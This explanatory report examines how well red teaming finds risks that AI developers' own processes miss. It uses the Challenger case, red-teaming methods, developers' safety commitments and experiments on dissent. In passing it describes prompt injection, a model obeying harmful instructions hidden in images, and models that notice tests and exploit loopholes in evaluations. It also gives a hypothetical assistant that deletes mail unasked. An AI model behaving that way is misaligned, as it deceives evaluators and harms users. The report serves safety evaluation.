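# How well red teaming finds AI risks that a developer's own processes miss

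## What red teaming is, and how an organisation stops seeing its own risks

A red team is a group that looks for failures in a system, a plan or a risk assessment by taking the view of an adversary or a critic. AI developers use red teams to test language models, and the products that run on them, before and after release. An internal red team works for the organisation whose work it tests. An external red team may be people the developer invites or hires, people a government sends, or members of the public. Developers also test their systems as they build them, so the value of a red team depends on what it finds that the developer's ordinary process would have missed.

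The name "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a table-top game of the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts agreed, wrongly, that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war, Israel set up a permanent devil's advocate unit inside military intelligence. Its head reports to the chief of military intelligence, not to the head of the research department, whose assessments the unit disputes. Computer security also adopted the practice. Majumdar and colleagues date its start at the US National Security Agency to the 1980s, when evaluators played the attacker against classified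 systems. In AI, the term spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The following summer, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024).

Red teaming often means something narrower in AI than it did in the army. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers who provoke a model into hateful, false or otherwise unwanted answers so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards. Majumdar and colleagues object that this leaves out most of the exercise's original purpose. They want red teams to question a project from the start, including whether the problem needs AI at all, and to examine the incentives and procedures around the model. This matters in practice because a team that only attacks a finished model can find its flaws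 but has no opportunity to notice a risk that was left off the list of things to attack.

Employees who red-team their own company's models know the technology and have secure jobs. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that non-disclosure agreements or company norms may stop them from raising a concern in public. External teams avoid some of these constraints, though a team that depends on the developer for its fee and for access to the model is not fully independent.

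### The risk process

A developer's risk process is how it identifies, tests, judges and signs off the risks of its AI systems. Companies arrange the steps differently, but roughly, staff first list what could go wrong. OpenAI, in a passage that Gillespie and colleagues quote, described starting from a hypothesis about which areas carry the highest risk, testing those areas and adjusting along the way. Evaluators then turn the list into tests and run them. Somebody compares the results with a standard for acceptable risk, and a manager or committee then approves the release, perhaps with conditions.

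At an AI developer, each level checks the work of the one below. Evaluators check the people who build the model, the risk function checks the evaluators' work, and the senior managers who sign off read the risk function's conclusions. The risk function is the staff who assess, oversee or audit risk rather than build the product. A red team can come in at any stage, but usually does so during testing. Everyone above the bottom level works largely from material that the level below has prepared, so if a risk is left out early, later reviewers have few chances to notice it.

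A blind spot is a risk that this process does not identify as needing a decision. The people involved may still know the underlying fact, as the engineers and managers of the US space shuttle did.

### The Challenger seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first, and the designers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had expected no hot gas to touch either ring. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the accident as her main case of what she called the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because nothing bad has yet followed. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gives enough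 detail to follow that process decision by decision.

The anomaly appeared in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, when inspectors found that hot gas had eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring. Under the original design standard, any erosion was a failure. Nobody reported it at the top level of the next Flight Readiness Review, the series of formal meetings that cleared each launch.

Thiokol's engineers then concluded that small blow holes in the insulating putty had caused the erosion by focusing a jet of gas on one point of the ring. They calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still held its seal, which left a margin of about five per cent.

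NASA formally accepted the erosion in March 1984, after two more rings eroded on a flight. An entry in its problem-tracking system included the two figures and the conclusion that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". At the top-level review, NASA cleared the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

From then on the engineers and managers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted. In January 1985 hot gas got past a primary ring in a joint between booster segments for the first time, and Thiokol recorded its resolution as "accept risk". The top-level review the next month called the condition acceptable, partly because of redundancy, although NASA had formally reclassified the joint in December 1982 as having no dependable backup. On a flight that April, one primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly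 twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, placed a launch constraint on the problem and then waived it for every later flight. His new explanation was that a leak check at too low a pressure had let a bad ring pass, and that a higher pressure would catch the next one. He later agreed with a commission member that the amount of erosion allowed for flight had risen as they saw more of it.

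The remedy contributed to the problem because the leak check blew holes in the putty. In the first nine flights, when the check used lower pressures, inspectors found one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the pressure, more than half of all missions had such damage. Witnesses from both organisations told the commission that they had understood the connection between the pressure and the damage.

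In *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan argues that this looked reasonable to the people doing it because of the pattern in which the evidence arrived. Signals were mixed, since a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers took this as proof that they had fixed the problem. Some signals were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened that belief, while the launch schedule left no time for a thorough analysis of a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

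The presidential commission put more of the blame on individual managers, who in its view had made flawed decisions and kept problems to themselves. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she too had at first suspected "amoral, calculating managers", but found from the documents that the organisation had consistently followed its own procedures. The second accident supports her reading, because NASA had moved or retired the managers responsible for the Challenger decision, but engineers and managers still came to treat foam breaking off the fuel tank much as others had treated eroding seals.

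Some engineers still recognised the danger, and her account should not suggest otherwise. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his management in writing that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life". Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, opened an October report with "HELP!" and came to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it solved the problem. When the commission asked whether he had voiced that view, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

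The case is uncomfortable for red teaming because NASA already had an adversarial review. The Flight Readiness Review had four tiers, was open to all, and existed to challenge the engineers' risk assessments. Vaughan argues that it failed because the reviewers depended on the project groups for information and analysis, so each tier passed on the judgement of the one below. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work keeps the people who oversee it from seeing how serious a problem is, even when nobody hides anything. NASA's internal safety staff got their funding and authority from the organisation they were meant to check, and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed, after many hours of testimony, that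 no witness had mentioned the safety staff, and nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference on the eve of the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found NASA's safety staff similarly silent 17 years later.

Both cases are known because they ended in disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often organisations accept an anomaly and turn out to be right. Vaughan warns about hindsight and notes that researchers know little about cases where someone stopped such a slide in time.

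### The same idea in AI products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI companies in a 2025 essay, whose central argument Simon Willison quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger is concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that a language model will read, and the model follows them. No vendor can guarantee that a model will always follow its proper instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Yet vendors increasingly let model output trigger consequential actions, such as sending a message or running a program. This usually goes well, and Rehberger argues that over time companies become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

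This is an argument by analogy, and it lacks the kind of record of dated decisions that the Challenger commission assembled. The AI case may be worse in one respect. Shuttle engineers recovered most of their boosters and could measure the damage after a safe flight, whereas a product that nobody has yet attacked has no damage to inspect. An attacker can also choose when to strike, whereas the danger to the shuttle depended partly on the weather in Florida.

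### Four kinds of miss

A developer's process can miss a risk in four ways. The example here is a hypothetical assistant that reads a customer's e-mail and can answer it.

- The risk was not thought of. Nobody asks what happens when two customers' assistants write to each other, and a pair of them agree a contract that neither owner wanted.
- The risk was thought of but not tested. The list includes bad medical advice in Portuguese, but no one on the team reads Portuguese, so all the tests are in English.
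- The developer tested for the risk in a way that could not show it. Evaluators check whether a hidden instruction can make the assistant forward private messages, using a test version with outgoing mail switched off. Nothing leaks.
- The risk was seen and accepted as normal. The assistant deletes a message without asking in one session out of 500. Staff log this before each release and no customer complains, so when the rate reaches one in 200 they compare it with the last figure instead of with zero.

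The remedy depends on why the organisation missed the risk. People with new ideas help if nobody thought of the risk, and more staff or time helps if nobody tested for it. If the test was faulty, the organisation needs someone to examine the test itself as well as its result.

A risk that colleagues have already accepted is the hardest for an insider to report, because the insider has nothing new to tell them. The deletions are already in the log, and the right people have signed off on them. Anyone who objects must say that the decision was wrong, often to the people who made it and sometimes after signing the form themselves, and the record so far supports the decision. Vaughan observes that people grow committed to a course of action once others know of it, and that newcomers who do find it strange may go along after hearing that "this is the way we do it here". She suggests bringing in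 outside observers and replacing them every year, before they absorb the organisation's culture. She adds that NASA had developed a habit of disregarding outside experts, which limits what outside observers can do on their own.

### Effectiveness as a chain

Finding a risk reduces no harm by itself. Someone with authority has to accept the finding, and someone has to fix the fault. Majumdar and colleagues make the practical version of this point: without tracking, prioritising, repairing and then verifying that the repair caused no new problem, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". The effectiveness of a red team, for risks that the developer's own process has missed, is therefore a product of three probabilities:

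effectiveness = P(the team finds the risk) × P(the organisation accepts the finding, once found) × P(the organisation fixes the fault, once accepted)

If, hypothetically, a team finds 60 per cent of such risks, managers accept 70 per cent of what it finds, and engineers fix half of what the managers accept, then the organisation fixes 21 per cent of the risks (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21) and about four in five remain in the product. A perfect red team would raise the share fixed only to 35 per cent. Raising the repair rate from 50 to 90 per cent instead would raise it to 38 per cent. The formula is crude, since it counts trivial and catastrophic faults alike and ignores the burden of false alarms. But it does help locate the failure in the Challenger case, where somebody was practically certain to find the eroded seals and the process failed at a later step.

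Most studies of red teaming measure only what testers find. Researchers can count findings from an afternoon's exercise, but accepting and fixing the problems takes a developer months, and the records are in company files that outsiders rarely see. The find rate in such a study is therefore an upper limit on the share of risks that the red team removes, and the true share may be much lower.

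## How red teams search for risks

In scoped red teaming, testers look for failures on a list set beforehand, such as a chatbot helping a user write a fraudulent email, while in open-ended red teaming they look for risks that nobody has listed. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes both. When OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, it often lets testers explore the model as they choose. For more structured tests, it names the subjects, specifies who might cause the harm and how, and tells testers how to present their findings.

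*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six published exercises from the early years of generative AI and found a trade-off between giving testers vague and specific instructions. Vague instructions are less likely to bias testers towards the developer's own priorities, but testers may spend their time on failures that matter little in actual use. Specific instructions keep testers on the risks the developer already expects, though they may well discover that one of these is worse than the developer thought.

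Red teams can search for risks in at least five ways. These differ mostly in what the team is allowed to see, which limits the kinds of missed risks it can find.

### Expert manual probing

Experts write inputs by hand, look at the outputs and decide what to try next. OpenAI has worked with outside experts this way since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022.

A campaign begins by choosing which subjects to test and who will test them. OpenAI's own staff usually make the initial choices, because they have seen the early test results and know how the company built the model. Ideally, each subject comes with a hypothesis about what the harm would be, who would suffer it, and who or what would cause it. The outside experts can then narrow or widen the search. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek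 power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and biased portrayals of people.

Next, OpenAI chooses which version of the model the experts will test. An early version without safeguards helps show what the model itself can do, but it can be awkward to use and shows little about how safe the final product will be. A later version lets the experts attack the safeguards. Only the released product is complete, including the monitoring and enforcement around the model, and customers already have it by then.

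The experts test the model through a programming interface, the ordinary consumer product, or a page that shows several of the model's answers side by side. They submit a record of each finding, usually with the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, and a severity rating with reasons. OpenAI's staff then check the finding against company policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave.

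Red teaming can reveal a risk that the developer had not thought of. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering. Ahmad and colleagues count this as discovering a novel risk. OpenAI then built safeguards, as well as tests that detect any departure from the preset voices.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80 operations by Microsoft's internal red team between 2021 and October 2024. The team starts with a harm the product could do and works backwards to how it might happen. It considers how people will use the product, because the same model could help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and mistakes about patients would matter far more. The person who triggers the harm may not be malicious, and in some operations the testers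 played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one.

Two of Microsoft's cases show why testers need to see the whole product. One model usually refused dangerous requests that the testers typed, but often complied when they put the instructions in a picture. Testing only typed requests would have made the model look safer than it was. In a video-processing product, the team found an outdated software component through which an attacker could have reached internal systems. The engineers updated and isolated the component. A team that only tried prompts on the AI model would have missed this fault because it was in ordinary software.

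Manual probing is good at finding risks that the developer never thought of or never tested, and a tester with enough freedom can also expose a faulty test. The results depend heavily on the choice of subjects, which determines which experts the developer invites. A company that sees no danger in a chemistry assistant is unlikely to hire chemists to attack it. Expert time is expensive, and the product may change soon after the experts finish. Ahmad and colleagues also expect the work to become harder as models improve, because testers will need to know more to judge the answers. If a tester reports a fault that the developer already knows about and accepts, the developer may reply that it is within policy.

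### Automated tests with a model as judge

An automated red team is a program that is given an objective, access to the target model and a limit on computing time. One model writes an input, the target model answers, and a judge, often another model, decides whether the answer is a failure. The program then varies the input or tries something else. Its output is a set of inputs that produced failures, with scores.

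Microsoft built an open-source tool called PyRIT to automate red teaming. It supplies prompts, rewrites or encodes them, runs attacks over several turns of conversation and scores the answers. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team can estimate how likely a failure is by repeating the runs. OpenAI uses automation to extend what people have found. After testers exposed gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards, staff used GPT-4 to generate more prompts based on theirs. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely.

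Some newer systems give the testing model more freedom and more access. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers asked an AI agent to work out whether someone had deliberately given a model harmful extra training. The agent could read the training data, question the model and run benchmarks in any order. It then reported a risk score from 0 to 10, along with its evidence. The researchers ran 20 separate audits for each model and each set of tools to measure how detection varied with access.

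Some automated tests observe an AI system without attacking it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an auditing model plays the system's user, continues a scenario that the researchers set up, and observes what the system does. The researchers tell the auditing model not to escalate or steer. A test like this could catch the hypothetical assistant that deletes e-mails without asking, because that assistant does so unprovoked.

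Automation is most useful for risks that the developer has thought of but not tested, because it can cover more languages, phrasings and combinations than people have time to try. Its results are only as reliable as the judge that decides whether each test exposed a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and the study of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where Microsoft relies on human experts. In *Offscript* (2025), a system that checks whether models follow users' custom instructions, a single model both writes the tests and detects the failures, and the researchers warn that the choice of model greatly affects the results. If that model misunderstands an instruction, it may write the wrong test and then misread the answer. Researchers have compared the success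 rates of automated and manual attacks, but these rates include only the failures that the judge detects.

The objective can also be too narrow. According to *AgentLens* (2026), common red-teaming tools, including PyRIT, mainly check whether a prompt can produce an unsafe reply. But an AI agent also has tools, memory and access to outside services, and its developers have no settled definition of its security boundary. *AgentLens* therefore maps an agent's components, connections and safeguards before choosing what to test.

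A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A large automated test can then miss the same risk thousands of times. The continuation audits use realistic messages and ordinary clutter for the target to look through to try to avoid this, but the researchers can't be sure that it works on every model.

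### Public and crowd exercises

In a crowd exercise, the organiser gives many people a task, a time limit and access to one or more models. The participants may be paid workers on an online platform or visitors to an event such as the one at DEF CON. They try to make a model fail, and the organiser collects their attempts. These exercises can produce a lot of data. Feffer and colleagues examined one that tested an early Anthropic model, from which the company published 38,961 attacks for other researchers to use.

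A crowd of testers has a wider range of languages, occupations and habits than a few experts, so someone in it may try something that no employee would think of. But short sessions limit the variety of what they try. Feffer and colleagues found that crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and that people at live events could complete only one. Some testers kept returning to the same kind of risk because it was easy to get a harmful answer there, and risks that take longer to expose may have gone entirely untested. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources, which Feffer and colleagues thought might produce more variety. Experts would still need to judge the results of such an exercise.

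A crowd can therefore find risks that nobody thought of and fill gaps in testing, but mostly where the failure is quick to produce and easy to recognise. Because participants see little beyond the model's answers, they can't tell whether an earlier test was faulty, or whether the developer has already logged a failure and decided to accept it. A newcomer might still report strange behaviour that the staff have stopped noticing, though the developer decides whether to treat it as a fault.

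### Challenging a written risk assessment

A red team can also attack the argument in a risk report, where a developer makes a written case, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. The reviewers break the report into claims. For each claim, they ask what evidence supports it, what else would have to be true for it to hold, and whether the test behind it could have given a different result if the claim were false. They then look for claims that the report should include but doesn't. Finally, they write a response in which they accept some claims, dispute others and ask for more evidence where they can't decide. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed developers' risk reports.

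This method is well suited to finding faulty tests. Suppose the report on the hypothetical e-mail assistant cites 1,000 trials in which no private message leaked, but outgoing mail was switched off throughout, which makes the trials worthless as evidence. Someone who tried the finished product for an afternoon might also find no leak and be reassured. A reviewer who asked for the test settings would learn that the mail was off.

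Feffer and colleagues wrote a list of questions for people planning red-team exercises, and several would be just as useful to a reviewer. They include why the developer chose one vulnerability over others, what level of risk it considers acceptable, and whether the testers had resources like those of a real adversary. From the answers, a reviewer may learn that the developer considered a risk but never tested for it, or that it has changed its acceptable level of risk since the last report.

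The weakness is that reviewers start from the developer's text. If it omits the deleted e-mails, the reviewers have to think to ask about them. NASA's senior reviewers had the same difficulty. Reviewers can also share the developer's assumptions, particularly in a small field where many of them trained together or used to work for the companies they review. Access to raw test results helps with omissions but does little about shared assumptions.

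### Work inside the company

A red team with access to staff and internal documents can study how the organisation reached its decisions. Majumdar and colleagues come closest to a plan for such work. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and give questions for each. At the start, they want the people involved to define what the system must never do as well as what it should do, because this often exposes hidden assumptions. During design, the red team asks whether the planned oversight is practical and will survive a failure. After release, it examines what the company monitors. They write that many organisations track basic technical measures but fail to watch for gradual decline or slow changes in behaviour.

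To find a risk that colleagues have accepted as normal, the red team could review the last several release decisions and compare each measurement with the original standard instead of with the previous release. It could also interview the evaluators separately from the managers who signed off, and trace a single concern from the person who raised it to the person who made the decision. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident did much the same, using documents and sworn testimony. The red team's findings and recommendations are about decisions. For example, it might find that managers changed a threshold twice without a written reason.

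Of the five methods, this one is the most likely to find a risk that the company has seen and accepted. It can also find risks that an employee thought of but could not get anyone to test. It is less likely to discover something entirely new about the model, unless the team also runs its own tests.

What a red team finds depends on what people are willing to tell it. Feffer and colleagues cite the security researchers Wood and Duggan, who warn that a red-team exercise is not an audit, and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible vulnerabilities. Majumdar and colleagues want staff to be able to discuss bad assumptions without blame, which is hard to arrange when the team is asking about a decision that a manager has already approved. The company may also control which documents the team sees. An internal team knows where to look, but it may have picked up the habits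 it is supposed to question.

### What companies have committed to

Most large developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The study was done for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. One criterion was a commitment to open-ended red teaming by third parties. Amazon scored 10 per cent on this criterion and the other eleven companies scored zero.

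To score well, a framework had to commit the company to an external search for unknown risks before release, describe the outside team's resources, time, access and expertise, and explain why they were adequate. The scale rises from 10 per cent, for a framework that barely acknowledges the idea, through 25, 50, 75 and 90 to 100 per cent. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises. One researcher gave the first score on this criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

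The table gives the results for open-ended red teaming and two related criteria, validation and monitoring. Validation means that outside experts review the company's account of how a risk could lead to harm, and are accountable for their opinions. Monitoring means a process for finding new risks after release and acting on them.

| Company | Open-ended, internal | Open-ended, third-party | Third-party validation of risk models | Monitoring for novel risks after release |
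|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 25% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

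Commitments that would support work inside the company were also weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving an internal audit function, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent. No company scored above 25 per cent for having a process for outsiders to review its methods for testing dangerous capabilities.

Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, so a zero means that a company has not promised a practice there, though it may still do it. OpenAI scored zero even though Ahmad and colleagues describe outside testers with open-ended instructions. Anthropic received no credit for open-ended red teaming that it had described in a 2022 research paper, because the scorers could not tell whether the company still did it. A company can also break a promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model and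 its tests, despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

The scores for individual companies call for some caution. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, and the Anthropic scores apply to a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The scoring also involves judgement, though less for a zero on a clear checklist than for a score in the middle of the scale. Still, a company that hasn't promised to do open-ended red teaming can drop it when a release is running late, and outsiders may never know.

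### The dispute over purpose

The best-known criticism of AI red teaming comes from Feffer and colleagues, who warned that it could become "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They examined six exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The public could see specific examples of the findings from only three. Where companies described their fixes at all, outsiders often could not tell whether they had worked.

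The lack of a cancelled release is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company that fixes a serious fault has a good reason to go ahead. The difficulty of checking the repairs is the more serious point. Feffer and colleagues also accept that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, and in every case they studied it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to its use as an answer to every regulatory concern. Their remedy is a set of questions for before, during and after an exercise:

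- Before it starts, the organisers should state which version they will test, for what threat, and how they will judge success.
- During the exercise, they should record who the testers are and what time, computing power, instructions and access they have.
- Afterwards, they should say who will see the report, who is responsible for each repair, and how anyone will check that it worked.

Majumdar and colleagues want a larger change, in which the red team examines the organisation as well as the model. A company could answer all of those questions about a model test without examining why it set a particular deadline or whom it rewards for meeting one. In their scheme, the red team would also use what it learns about the organisation to help decide what to test in the model. They admit that this would need cooperation across departments, which many companies would find difficult, and they do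 not report a trial of the complete scheme.

Practitioners concede much of this. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current practice and respond with case studies from real products. They argue that red teaming can define new kinds of harm, which a standard benchmark can't do because it is built around harms that were already known. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, through repeated rounds of attack and repair like those Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models, but they do not claim that red teaming can make a system safe. Ahmad and colleagues cite the security-theatre paper and agree that red teaming is "not a panacea". They add that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and some means of holding companies accountable for the risks it uncovers.

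The practitioners have not taken up the wider job that Majumdar and colleagues propose. In both companies' accounts, the red team tests models and products, and other people decide what to do about the results. Microsoft explicitly divides the work, making the red team responsible for identifying risks and the product teams responsible for fixing them. This lets the red team concentrate on finding faults but leaves it poorly placed to notice when a product team has begun to accept them.

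## Experiments on dissent, foresight and independent inspection

When a product team has begun to accept a fault, the simplest way to get it questioned is to appoint a critic. Psychologists have tested for decades whether groups think better with one, and economists have experimented with changing who chooses, pays and checks inspectors. None of the experiments below involved AI, and most of the psychological ones were short exercises with nothing at stake, so some results apply to red teams better than others.

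### Appointed and genuine dissent

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a plan, whatever they privately believe. Early experiments often used business strategy. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), participants read about a company and proposed strategies for it. Some had only an expert's analysis. Others also had help from a devil's advocate or from dialectical inquiry, which counters the expert's plan with one based on opposite assumptions.

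Such experiments gave conflicting results, and in 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also describe past research as favouring both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over relying on an expert without any built-in conflict. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry but took longer to finish their plans.

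These comparisons show that an appointed critic is better than no critic. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an appointed critic is as good as a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes their experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that appeared to come from other group members, though the experimenters had written them in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low payment. Another member, person B, either agreed or argued for a high one. B's dissent was presented either as B's true opinion or as a role the experimenter had assigned. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in their effect had to come from the role.

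Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts and separated original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said. The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held. In a second study, published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues varied whether the advocate's real opinion was unknown to the group, known to match the assigned argument, or known to contradict it. They also scored the number and quality of participants' solutions. The authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, including the one who believed the assigned argument.

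One explanation is that people can attribute an assigned objection to the assignment, and answer it without asking whether they might be wrong. Red teamers face the same problem, because everyone knows they are paid to object. But unlike person B, they can often demonstrate the failure. If a tester can make the e-mail assistant forward a private message while the product manager watches, the tester's sincerity hardly matters. The problem is probably more serious when a red team disputes the reasoning in a risk report and has only arguments to offer.

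Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all the members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured confirmatory information seeking, the tendency of a group to ask mainly for material that supports the option it already prefers. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, and the groups' confidence helped explain the difference.

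The measure resembles how evaluators choose tests in a risk process. Staff who are sure a model is safe may choose tests it will pass. But a less biased search doesn't guarantee a better answer, so it helps to have an experiment in which the answer is known.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. No member had enough information to identify the best candidate alone, so the group had to pool what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when nobody's first choice was correct. A dissenter can therefore be useful without being right, because the argument brings out facts that the others would not have shared. Knowledge is divided in a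 similar way among an AI developer's employees. One may know that the assistant sometimes deletes messages, and another that a hospital is about to start using it.

A manager can assign somebody to criticise a plan but can't make them genuinely disagree with it. The researchers in both experiments dealt with this by asking for people's preferences before forming the groups. A developer could do the same by collecting written opinions before a review and making sure that at least one sceptic takes part. It could also choose an external red team partly because its members are known to disagree with the company's view of a risk. Outsiders with no opinion of their own would be closer to devil's advocates than to genuine dissenters.

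Laboratory exercises miss some of the harm that disagreement does in organisations. When De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of conflict in teams, they found that teams that disagreed more about the task tended to perform worse and have less satisfied members. These findings are correlations, and a team may argue because its work is going badly, but they still give reason to doubt that more dissent is always better. A later review, *Dissent as a facilitator* (Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang, 2009), concluded that researchers need to learn more about how organisations can best use dissent.

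### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, everyone in the group acts as a critic for an hour or so. The leader describes the plan and then asks the group to imagine that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including any they would normally leave out for the sake of politeness or politics. They read these out in turn, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article.

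Klein's evidence was a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that imagining the event had happened increased the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not support the word "correctly".

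A red team that lists thirteen suspected risks instead of ten has done better only if the extra three include something worth testing. Otherwise, its experts have wasted time on false alarms.

Klein also helped test the premortem directly, with Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins, in a study that appears in ISCRAM's *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* from a 2010 conference on crisis management. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. One condition was a baseline, and the others used a general critique, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, or a premortem. Participants rated their confidence in the plan several times. The premortem lowered confidence more than any other method, and by Collins's account its effect was about twice that of either list. After participants suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem condition.

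Lower confidence is an improvement only if people started out too confident. Planners often are, but the experiment could not establish that the participants were too confident about this plan, because nobody carried it out. It also could not show whether they had identified the faults that would have mattered in an epidemic.

An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes, came closer to testing for correct answers. Teams of four to six experienced programme managers and engineers, 101 people in all, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near the target, to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics rated each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used, and counted it as a quality risk if it scored above 70 on both scales. Because the plan came from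 a real case, the panel could also check whether a team had predicted the serious events that the original planners had missed.

Teams that used a premortem found more quality risks than teams using ordinary brainstorming, and were better at predicting the missed events. This is the best evidence here that imagining failure can reveal a risk nobody had thought of. But it comes from a single historical case about a weapon, and premortems were compared with brainstorming, not with an outside team that attacked the plan.

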